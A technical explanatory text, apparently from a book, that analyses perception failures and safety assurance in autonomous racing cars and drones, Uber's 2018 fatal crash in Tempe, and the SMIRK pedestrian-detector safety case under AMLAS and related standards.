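Only two of the five cars in the race at Imola, Italy, on 5 September 2026 were still running at the end. *A2RL’s first international race brings autonomous thrills to legendary circuit* reports that TUM's car returned to the pits with a brake fault before the start. In *UAE’s Kinetiz wins A2RL’s first international autonomous car race in Italy*, the Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reports that the leader, Unimore, had a technical failure and stopped abruptly. PoliMOVE, which had been following within a second, hit it from behind. Kinetiz took the lead and won, ahead of Constructor.

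A2RL's press release (2026) says PoliMOVE was unable to avoid the collision, but gives no cause for Unimore's failure beyond a technical issue. A car following one second behind can avoid a crash if it brakes as hard as the car ahead and starts braking within a second of it. Without the actual gap, the braking data and the detector's output, it's impossible to tell whether PoliMOVE's perception was late, its prediction was wrong, or it had no room.

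### A drone that recognises gates

Racing drones fly through a series of gates, and their software has a map of the gates. The perception module therefore has to estimate the drone's position quickly enough for the drone to steer through the next gate.

In 2022, the University of Zurich's Swift became the first autonomous drone to beat champion-level human pilots in races. It was described in a 2023 publication, and Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) summarise its design in *MonoRace*. A stereo camera unit estimated the drone's movement from images and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, and a neural network detected the gates. Swift also used a learned model of its measurement errors, trained with motion capture, in which external equipment records the drone's true position. A second neural network, trained by trial and error in simulation, chose the thrust and rotation.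 Swift won several heats on an indoor track, flying at up to about 22 metres per second.

*MonoRace* mainly describes a drone from TU Delft in the Netherlands. It won the main time trial at A2RL's drone competition in April 2025, where the rules banned motion capture and limited each drone to one camera plus inertial sensors. The track had 11 gates with openings 1.5 metres wide. TU Delft's software worked in three stages:

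1. A neural network called GateNet marked the pixels in each image that belonged to a gate. The team trained it mostly on synthetic images.
2. Hand-written code fitted straight lines to the marked pixels, took their intersections as corners and rejected corners that didn't fit the expected view. It then calculated where the camera must be for the corners to appear there, and a Kalman filter combined this position with the inertial readings.
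3. A small neural network, trained in simulation, turned the estimated position and motion into motor commands 500 times a second.

The filter in the second stage trusts a camera position less when the gate is far away or few corners are visible. It sets the variance of the position error to

σ² = 0.02 d² / (N_c² × N_g)

where d is the distance to the gate in metres, N_c the number of corners and N_g the number of gates in view. With eight corners of one gate at 4 metres, the assumed error σ is about 7 centimetres. With four corners at 10 metres, it is about 35 centimetres, so the camera corrects the estimate much less strongly. The filter also rejects camera positions that are too far from its own prediction, and it allows a larger difference when its prediction is uncertain.

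This filter let the drone tolerate many missing detections. On its fastest successful flight, the software found enough corners to compute a position from the camera in only 963 of 1,620 images. For the other 41%, it relied on the inertial sensors. A perception module can therefore fail on many single images without endangering the vehicle, provided the gaps are short and the estimator accurately tracks how quickly its error grows.

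### Crashes and small experiments

The drone then beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. It finished the first two rounds in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the faster time in the runner-up heat was 19.14 seconds. The results list a cross instead of a time for all three of its opponents, and for the drone in the final. The crosses presumably mark unfinished flights, so the final is little evidence that the drone was reliable.

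TU Delft's most cautious controller completed 38 of 43 flights. Each flight lasted about 23 seconds, so the five mishaps occurred in roughly a quarter of an hour of flying. Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of the mishaps to development or hardware problems. The simulator predicted lap times well but crash rates poorly, because it did not model errors in the camera-based position estimate.

The faster controller that won the time trial crashed on two of its seven flights. In both crashes, the acceleration exceeded the accelerometer's 16 g range, and the wrong readings caused errors in the position estimate. The team added a hand-written check that compares the measured acceleration with the value predicted by a physical model of the drone. If the two differ by more than 22 m/s², the filter uses the model's value instead. Two of the four flights without the check succeeded, as did all three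 flights with it.

Three successes are weak evidence, because a drone that still crashed half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of three successes in a row. Solving (1 − p)³ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of 63% on the crash rate. A replay of the crash data is more convincing, because the corrected filter tracked the drone into the gate it hit, while the original filter's estimate diverged from its actual path.

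A faulty camera cable also corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images on ten recorded flights. Two of these flights crashed, one after the camera failed completely and the other with 75% of its images corrupted. The drone completed the course with half its images corrupted, because GateNet found no gates in the damaged areas and the hand-written checks rejected most of the remaining errors.

One experiment tested how the software prepares images for GateNet, which processes a small square image. The software predicts where the next gates will appear and crops the camera picture to that area. Compared with shrinking the whole picture, this produced 36% more corners and 25% more images from which the software could calculate a position. But the comparison used the three fastest successful flights, so it doesn't show how the method performs when the position estimate is already badly wrong and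 the software crops the wrong area. It also doesn't compare a learned gate detector with a hand-written one.

The team also used flight data to recalibrate the camera, since its flexible mount shifted after impacts. After a crash or repair, the drone flew a lap with a cautious controller. A program then searched for the camera angles at which the mapped gates best overlapped the gates GateNet had marked, and the team used those angles for later flights. In ten simulated tests, the team gave each angle a random error of up to 2 degrees, or 1 degree on average. The search reduced the average error to 0.14 degrees in pitch, 0.49 in roll and 0.71 in yaw.

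TU Delft's drone, which could not detect other drones, flew into another team's drone while lapping it in a four-drone race. TU Delft finished third.

### How much a race can prove

A race organiser decides in advance almost everything a car will encounter. Before TUM's first outing, *Indy Autonomous Challenge* (2022) called racing "inherently safe" because of the precautions at the track. A circuit is therefore a good place to try risky software, but race results can't be used to estimate how often a detector would miss a pedestrian. Even the other cars may need little attention. The two cars in a head-to-head race stay on lines that don't cross, according to *From Zero to High-Speed Racing* (2025). The first version of that team's software, built for solo laps, had no perception module for opponents.

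Racing for prizes also rewards taking risks. TU Delft entered its fastest controller against the human pilots although it had a more reliable one. That was sensible in a knockout race, but a carmaker that made the same choice would be negligent. However, *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a slower system that reached podium places in the same competition. Its top speed in the time trial was 43.2 km/h, less than half of TU Delft's.

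TUM and TU Delft wrote their detailed papers after winning, and both were frank about their crashes. But as with the DARPA races, a win doesn't show which part of the design was responsible. If six of eight teams had run a neural network beside a clustering program, one of them would probably have won even if the combination made no difference. Testing whether the combination helped would require the losing teams' designs and logs, or one car that drives the same laps with each detector switched off in turn.

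### What could carry over to road vehicles

Using two different detectors also makes sense on the road, provided engineers check what the detectors share, including any filter that runs before both. They would also have to handle many more false alarms, because streets are full of harmless clusters.

The lesson about delay applies directly to road cars. TUM's car took about 0.37 seconds from a lidar reading, through clustering, to a response from the steering or brakes. At 30 metres per second, a normal motorway speed, a car travels about 11 metres in that time. A tracker can estimate where another car has moved during the delay, but only by assuming that it kept moving the same way. TU Delft's accelerometer check could also work on road cars, because any vehicle has physical limits that software can use to test a sensor.

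Many of the racing shortcuts would be dangerous on a road. TUM's tracker deleted everything outside the track, which on a street would include a child about to step off the kerb. It also began each track by assuming that the other car was travelling in the same direction at a similar speed, a poor first guess for oncoming traffic. The camera network estimated distance from the known height of a racing car:

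distance = focal length × real height / height in the image

If a road vehicle used this formula and assumed that every pedestrian was 1.8 metres tall, it would calculate that a 1.2-metre-tall child 20 metres away was 30 metres away, and it would brake too late.

The emergency responses would also need replacing for ordinary roads. When TUM's 2024 software detected that driving was no longer safe, its last resort was to apply all the brakes and straighten the steering. On a racing circuit, a car that does this usually heads toward a run-off area or a barrier, but on a bend in an ordinary road it may head into oncoming traffic.

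## Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, 2018: a learned classifier feeding hand-written rules

TUM's racing car responded to danger by applying all its brakes, but Uber, which tested its cars in ordinary traffic, relied mainly on the operator behind the wheel in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The automated driving system was in control, and the operator had been looking down until a second before the impact.

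The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car was a Volvo XC90 with a lidar on the roof, eight radars, and cameras facing in every direction. Its automated system could drive only on routes Uber had mapped, at up to 45 mph, by day or night. The system logged no sensor failure on the trip. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber had calibrated the sensors five days earlier, so a calibration error is unlikely to have caused the crash.

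The NTSB does not identify which parts of its software Uber trained on data, noting only that developing such systems relies on machine learning. The classifier was very probably learned, since hand-written classifiers were rare by 2018. The path prediction and braking followed explicit rules with fixed conditions and limits.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's logs. "Other" was the software's class for an unknown object.

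| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
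| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency, suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm, plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

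The car slowed slightly before the emergency only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The radar detected Herzberg when the car was about 107 metres away, and the software kept tracking something at her position until the crash. The system would have passed a test that only checked whether it reported an obstacle.

Herzberg was walking from left to right across the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of her, the side she was walking towards. This would have been a sensible plan for a stationary object, but it stopped being possible 0.3 seconds later.

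### How a walking pedestrian became stationary

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class. If it classified an object in a traffic lane as a vehicle or bicycle, it generally predicted that the object would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other", treated it as stationary, and ignored it unless it was already in the car's path. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

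The road widths in the NTSB report allow a rough estimate of what those positions would have shown. At 5.6 seconds before impact, Herzberg was about 3 metres from the median, the strip dividing the two directions of traffic. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left lane, about 6 metres from the median. Her speed across the road was therefore about

(6 − 3) / (5.6 − 3.9) ≈ 1.8 metres per second

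which is a brisk walk. The left lane was 4.1 metres wide, so at that speed she would cross it in 2.3 seconds and enter the car's lane about 1.6 seconds before the car reached her. The log does place her partly in that lane at 1.5 seconds. A straight line through two old positions would have predicted the conflict while the car was still 74 metres away.

After the software changed her classification, it had only one position for her. Calculating a speed takes two, so the software predicted that she would stay where she was, 4.1 metres from the car's lane, and that the car would drive past her.

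The lost history only partly explains the wrong predictions. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the class stayed "bicycle" while Herzberg walked about 2 metres sideways. The software gained a second of new history in that time, yet it kept predicting that the bicycle would travel along the left lane. It seems to have given more weight to the assumed goal than to the measured movement.

Under a further rule, the software assigned no goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators' statement that the design lacked "a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured velocity if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

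A stable and correct classification might have saved her even with the old rules, and in that sense the classifier was at fault. Adding a crossing goal for pedestrians would not have helped on its own, because the software would not have applied it to an object classified as a bicycle. Keeping the object's history might not have been enough either, judging by that one second of steady classification.

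But a classifier will sometimes mislabel a person pushing a bicycle, and the next module has to cope with that. Discarding the past positions when a label changes makes sense if the new label means a new object, but it fails if the object is the same. The two modules could each have passed separate tests, because someone testing the prediction rules would naturally use objects with steady labels. To expose the fault, a tester would have had to use an object whose label kept changing. A careful reader of the hand-written rule could also have asked what would happen in that case.

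Uber could also have reduced the flicker between classes. Years earlier, Junior's software combined evidence from many scans, so one odd scan rarely changed an object's class. Uber's scheme for combining sensors gave priority to more recent detections, which may have made the class change more often.

### The second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected one, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay also gave the operator time to take over, but the car sounded no alert when the delay began.

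If the car could still avoid the collision after that second without exceeding the limits, it braked. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

The missing second is an obvious target for blame, but the limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered at least as much. At 5 m/s³, the car needed 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, and only 1.2 seconds remained. If it had begun braking at once within that limit, it would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. (These estimates assume that the brakes respond instantly and that she was still in the car's path.)

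The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which could have served as a separate runtime monitor. Uber's system switched this braking off whenever it took control of the car, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before the expected impact, avoided her in 17 cases, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

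The simulation is probably optimistic, because Volvo assumed ideal sensors and specified the pedestrian function only for speeds up to 43 mph. The NTSB also cites a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, in which a real XC90 either avoided a moving dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it. The production system might well have handled this crossing better than the experimental system that replaced it.

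### What the operator was doing

Uber required its operators to watch the road with their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. Footage from the car's inward-facing camera shows that this operator was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier. In the last three minutes before the impact, she looked down 23 times. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

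The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which operators used to record unusual events, but the tablet's log shows no interaction at the time.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Its figures may be cautious, because they allow the driver 1.9 seconds to start braking after the car came out of a bend 74 metres from Herzberg. The Volvo could stop from 44 mph in about 21 metres at the deceleration the police measured, which would leave about 2.7 seconds to start braking.

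It is less certain how early a driver would have noticed Herzberg. In a night-time test, a police officer driving the car could see a colleague in dark clothes from 194 metres away, but he was driving at 5 mph and knew where to look. Herzberg appears on the dashcam video only 2 seconds before impact, although investigators who visited the site found visibility much better than the video suggests.

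Uber's plan also depended on an operator reacting very quickly. Earlier in the same trip, the system had sounded an alert because it was about to disengage, and the operator took control three seconds later. That situation was less urgent, but the emergency design allowed only one second, with no alert during it.

### Why people are poor monitors

The NTSB calls the problem automation complacency, meaning that people monitor a system less carefully as they come to trust it. It cites evidence from simulated industrial control, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. It had also found that drivers relied too heavily on automation in two recent crashes of cars with driver assistance. According to the research it reviews, complacency is lower in simple tasks, and people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

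The operator had driven this route in autonomous mode 73 times. If the car had needed her to intervene once every 1,000 laps on average, she would have had a 93% chance (0.999⁷³) of never having to do so. Each uneventful lap would have made watching seem less necessary, but even 73 perfect laps would show only that the failure rate was below about 4% per lap, at 95% confidence (3/73).

Better automation can therefore make the whole arrangement less safe. Let f be the chance that the system fails on a lap, and m the chance that the person misses the failure. A failure gets past both with probability

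f × m

If the system fails once in 100 laps and the person misses 10% of failures, one lap in 1,000 goes wrong. If engineers halve the system's failure rate but the person now misses 30% of failures, 1.5 laps in 1,000 go wrong. These numbers are invented, and the NTSB gives no measured miss rate for test drivers. But a higher miss rate can outweigh a more reliable system, so an assessor needs to measure the miss rate m under realistic conditions, after many uneventful hours, instead of assuming that a trained person will notice failures.

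Uber knew that some operators broke its phone policy, but it did not check systematically how common this was, even though its cars recorded them. Supervisors rarely watched the videos, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's checks caught 18 operators breaking the policy. The company retrained nine of them and fired the other nine.

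Until autumn 2017, Uber also put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. A second person might have noticed the pedestrian, or noticed that the operator was looking at a phone.

### The operator, the software or the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, inadequate oversight of operators and inadequate measures against complacency, which it attributed to a poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

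Others assign more responsibility to the machine or to the design of the operator's job. After the preliminary report, Raj Rajkumar of Carnegie Mellon University told the Arizona radio station KJZZ (2018) that the software should have predicted the collision course earlier. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green argues that driving so many routine laps made the operator's loss of vigilance inevitable, and he calls it inexplicable that the investigators still named the operator as the probable cause. He objects to the term "automation complacency" because it attributes the fault to the operator's state of mind.

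Green's argument is stronger as a criticism of Uber's design than as a defence of the operator. Much vigilance research concerns people who are trying to watch but gradually stop noticing things. This operator's phone began streaming at 9:16 p.m., before the car reached a public road, so she wasn't simply losing concentration. The NTSB describes her behaviour both as deliberate distraction and as a typical effect of complacency. Both descriptions can be true if dozens of easy laps had persuaded her that watching television was safe.

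The operator's distraction explains why the last safeguard failed, but not why the car needed it. Uber had anticipated the hazard, since it used motorised dummies to train operators to watch for jaywalkers. Yet its software did not assign jaywalkers the goal of crossing the road, and the company had removed the second operator and switched off Volvo's emergency braking. Each decision had a practical reason, but together they left one distracted person to compensate for known weaknesses in the software. Poor safety management therefore seems the most useful diagnosis for preventing another crash.

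More laps might not have revealed the problem. Uber's fleet had already driven this route about 50,000 times, but a lap could reveal it only if someone crossed in front of the car away from a crosswalk and the operator let the software respond.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. The new software kept an object's history when its class changed and could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road at any point. Uber removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe. It also moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

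Uber put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and created a separate safety department. As of the NTSB's final report, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

Uber reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. The new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, correctly predicted her path, and braked in time. This is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself on a crash it had already studied. Because the new software classified her correctly, the test also doesn't show whether the revised rules would work if her classification kept changing, as it did in the original crash.

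Uber also reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms at speeds up to 25 mph. Braking distance at 25 mph is about a third of what it is at 44 mph, the car's speed in Tempe, so the software can wait longer for clear evidence before it has to brake. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often the same car would brake unnecessarily at 44 mph.

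## SMIRK: a safety case for a learned pedestrian detector

Uber held back its car's braking because it feared false alarms. Developers rarely publish how they weighed the risk of false alarms against that of missing a pedestrian. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published the full safety argument for SMIRK, a research system that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians in camera images and brakes for them. They also released the code, 185 GB of images and the test records.

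A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. SMIRK's safety case covers only the learned component. The stated use is limited to a simulator, and SMIRK's developers warn against ever putting it in a real vehicle.

### A radar, a detector and a guard

SMIRK is a driver-assistance system that only brakes, while a person drives. A radar tracks objects ahead, and hand-written code calculates how soon the car would hit each one. When that time falls below 4 seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, a small version (about 7.5 million parameters) of a popular open-source detector. The network draws a box around anything it classifies as a pedestrian.

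A second network then compares the contents of the box with what it learned from the training images and rejects anything too different. A few hand-written rules discard physically impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection passes these checks, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can. The second network checks only what the detector has found, so it can't recover a pedestrian the detector missed.

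SMIRK's operational design domain is very simple. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings and green fields on either side, on a clear day with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The team chose this narrow domain so that it could finish a complete safety case, which still needed 34 documents, datasets and other items of evidence.

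### Where the required numbers came from

The team followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages, each of which ends with a written argument linking the evidence to a claim. AMLAS was designed mainly for models trained in advance on labelled examples, so it suits a frozen component like SMIRK's but not an adaptive one.

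Stage one sets the scope by working out what the component must do for the whole system to be safe. At a workshop, the SMIRK team identified two hazards. The first is missing a pedestrian, which is very severe, but the driver can still brake. The second is "ghost braking", or braking for something that isn't a pedestrian, which can also be fatal and which the driver has almost no chance to counteract.

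In stage two, the team turned these hazards into requirements for the learned component. It must detect at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres, miss no more than 7% within 50 metres, and produce at most one false positive per thousand images within 80 metres. It must also locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres and process at least ten images a second.

The 80-metre limit makes sense, since a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in 4 seconds. But if a pedestrian runs towards the car at 15 km/h, the 4-second warning begins at 94 metres, where none of the accuracy figures apply. The car and pedestrian close the extra 14 metres in about 0.6 seconds, so the gap matters little, but a reviewer should still expect the safety case to mention it.

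The 93% figure is harder to defend. The team took it from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that SMIRK could meet it, rather than calculating it from an acceptable number of injuries.

Paterson and colleagues outline how such a calculation could work for a stop-sign detector. An assessor decides how many missed signs are acceptable per thousand miles and divides by the number of signs the car will encounter in that distance. To use invented numbers, if one miss is acceptable in 10,000 miles and the car encounters 5,000 signs over that distance, it can miss 0.02% of them. The assessor then works out how many camera images of each sign the detector has to get right. Their example requires 95% of images but doesn't show the arithmetic behind that figure. They list the choice of precise measures among AMLAS's open questions.

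### Eight people and five shapes

A training set partly specifies what a learned detector should do, so under AMLAS developers must also write requirements for the data. In stage three, they have to argue that the data are relevant to the intended use, complete, balanced and accurately labelled. SMIRK's data must include pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres and at every pace from standing to running. Each labelled box must contain the whole person and be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the tightest possible box.

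The simulator supplied eight human figures. The team scripted 616 walks for each, and another 100 scenes in which simple shapes slid across the road. It then divided the data by figure:

| Use | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Training and tuning | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal testing | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
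| Verification | Woman in business clothes, boy, male road worker | Cube, pyramid |

This is a stricter test than shuffling all the images together, because the network can't succeed by recognising clothing from the training images. It also weakens the claim that the data is balanced. The team designed the full dataset to reflect the demographics of Swedish pedestrian deaths, with 12.5% children against 12% in the accident statistics, but the detector trained on two men, one woman and no children.

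Stage four covers training. The team kept all images from one walk together so that nearly identical frames could not inflate the tuning results. It set the detector's confidence threshold at 0.448 to meet the limit on false positives.

A detection counts as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the total area they cover. A box around only a pedestrian's upper body may therefore count as a false positive, even though braking would be the right response. Borg and colleagues report that the project members took a long time to agree on what these measures meant.

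In internal testing, the detector alone produced false positives in 0.42% of images within 80 metres, four times the limit. The guard reduced this to 0.012%. It raised the miss rate within 50 metres from 0.28% to 0.31%, so it seemed to have almost no drawback.

### The road worker

In stage five, verification, engineers from a partner company who had not helped develop the model tested it on 208,884 images of the remaining figures.

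| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, well within the limit. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the last row of the table shows that it fails one. Their written requirement allows repeated misses in 1% of sequences, while their results table applies a limit of 3%. With the guard, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

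The other percentages use an odd denominator: all images, including about 5,900 within 80 metres that contain no pedestrian. If only images with a pedestrian count, SMIRK with its guard detected 98%, which is better than 94.4%. The same choice makes the false positive rate look lower. About 300 of the detector's 330 false positives within 80 metres came from images without a pedestrian, so its false alarm rate on those images was about 5%. The guard removed all the false positives caused by shapes, but the choice of denominator matters for any detector without a guard, since a country road is empty most of the time.

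The team also published results for separate groups, which makes it possible to see where the misses were. These are counts of images:

| Images | Number with a pedestrian | Missed by detector alone | Missed with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 m | 87,012 | 165 | 2,927 |
| 50 to 80 m | 65,174 | 45 | 45 |
| Beyond 80 m | 50,526 | 4,045 | 4,045 |
| Woman in business clothes | 67,569 | 74 | 87 |
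| Boy | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Road worker | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 |

Nearly all the misses beyond 80 metres involve the boy, who covers very few pixels at that distance. Within 50 metres, SMIRK missed him in only 0.81% of images. Borg and colleagues identify children as the most troublesome group and use these figures to argue that SMIRK meets the requirements even for them.

The road worker is the more serious case close to the car. The detector recognised him in almost every image, but the guard then rejected 2,546 of those correct detections, all within 50 metres. These account for 92% of the guard's wrong rejections. If he appears in about a third of the close images, the guard rejected him in roughly 9% of them, above the 7% limit for misses. SMIRK passes because the limit applies to the average across all three figures. However, SMIRK is also required to identify pedestrians whatever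 their appearance. The team's log of known errors lists children and partly hidden pedestrians but not the road worker, whom a driver might well expect to meet on a country road.

Internal testing had suggested that the guard had almost no downside, but the held-out results showed otherwise. The team misread those held-out results, but published them in enough detail for anyone to find the error.

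### How the guard recognises the unfamiliar

SMIRK's guard detects out-of-distribution inputs, meaning those unlike the training data, with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder was trained on the detector's training images. It compresses about 30,000 numbers into 1,024, so it can't copy the image and has to learn patterns that recur in the training images. It should therefore rebuild a familiar pedestrian well and an unfamiliar object badly.

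The software measures the damage as the mean squared error:

error = average of (original pixel − rebuilt pixel)²

Suppose four pixels have brightness 0.20, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.50, and the network reconstructs them as 0.25, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.60. The squared differences are 0.0025, 0.0025, 0 and 0.01, and their average is 0.00375. This is slightly below SMIRK's threshold of 0.004, so the guard would narrowly accept the input.

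At first the team gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone on the road changed too little of the image to be detected. The final version receives only the contents of the detector's box, stretched to the usual proportions of a pedestrian. This works better for shapes, but probably makes the autoencoder less sensitive to changes in the wider scene. It couldn't reliably distinguish cylinders from pedestrians within 10 metres of the car, so the team switched it off at that range.

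A low error means that the autoencoder can rebuild the picture, not that the detector has classified it correctly. Suppose an advertising board shows a life-size photograph of a man in a suit. The autoencoder was trained on images of a man in a suit and would rebuild this one well, so SMIRK could brake for the board if the radar reported it in the car's path.

The detector can also miss a pedestrian in a familiar scene. On its own, it missed 165 pedestrians within 50 metres. It missed the same number of people cut off by the edge of the picture, so these are very probably the same images. The guard could not catch these misses because there was no box for it to examine.

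The detector can be right about an unfamiliar input. It correctly detected the road worker, but the guard rejected the detection, presumably because nobody in the training images wore work clothes. The guard also follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so a single rejection holds for as long as the object is in view. If the guard wrongly rejects a pedestrian at 45 metres, SMIRK won't brake for him at 30 metres, even if the image is much clearer by then.

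### Deployment in a simulator

Stage six tests the component inside the complete system. The team listed three starting positions, three distances, six figures, three walking speeds, five directions and three car speeds, which give 2,430 combinations. It chose 25 of them to represent the rest. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. It never braked in the 13 scenarios with shapes. The team then repeated all the tests with random changes of up to 10%, and SMIRK passed again.

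To pass a test, SMIRK only had to start braking. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away while it drove at 16 metres per second. They would meet in about a second, which is long enough for hard braking to slow a car considerably, but the car hit the pedestrian at 15.99 metres per second. Borg and colleagues note that the speed barely changed but don't explain why. The radar may have reported the likely collision late. The test could not have exposed this delay, because it timed SMIRK's response from the radar's report.

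The 25 scenarios also don't include every pair of values at least once, such as each figure with each direction, as the team says they do. Six figures and five directions make 30 pairs, too many for 25 scenarios to cover. Only the woman in business clothes comes straight at the car, and that was the test with the unexplained impact speed. Some combinations can't lead to a collision and are reasonable to leave out, but a boy running down the middle of the road could be hit.

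AMLAS also requires developers to plan for the component's operation after deployment. Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which a runtime monitor such as SMIRK's guard performs, from offline monitoring, in which people watch for changes that make the original requirements unsuitable. When the guard rejects an input, the system's safe response is to refrain from braking and leave the driver in control.

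This fallback is reasonable for SMIRK because the driver is always driving, and a miss leaves her no worse off than in an ordinary car. It would be useless in a car without a driver, where a developer would have to either treat an unfamiliar object ahead as a reason to slow down or add an independent second detector.

Everything measured in the project depends on the simulation. The labels are perfect because the simulator knows where each figure is. The background barely changes except for the clouds, and nothing appears on the road unless a script puts it there. The detector learned to tell people from shapes only after the team added cylinders to its training images, so it might react unpredictably to a deer or a wheelie bin. All pedestrians have the same radar signature, and all shapes share a simple one, so radar detection was easier than it would be on a road. In earlier work, members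 of the team found that nearly identical scenarios could give considerably different results in two simulators.

### Four standards

A neural network can work as designed and still fail to detect a child. ISO 26262, the established car safety standard, covers malfunctions, so it does little to address this kind of failure. Three newer documents cover more of the problem.

| Document | Subject | What it asks of a learned component | Edition |
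|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | Safety measures in proportion to the risk if it malfunctions | Second edition, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a fault, such as a sensor that can't cope with low sun | A search for conditions that cause errors, and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable | First edition, 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements for the model and its data, testing, monitoring in use and new approval after changes | First edition, 2024 |
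| UL 4600 | Safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision | Evidence about training, data and performance as part of a case for the whole vehicle | Third edition, 2023 |

ISO 21448 was still a draft when the SMIRK team used it. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue more quickly than a full standard, and it supplements the two older ISO standards. Under UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, developers set and defend their own targets and have the result independently assessed. SMIRK would fall outside the scope of UL 4600 because a person is driving.

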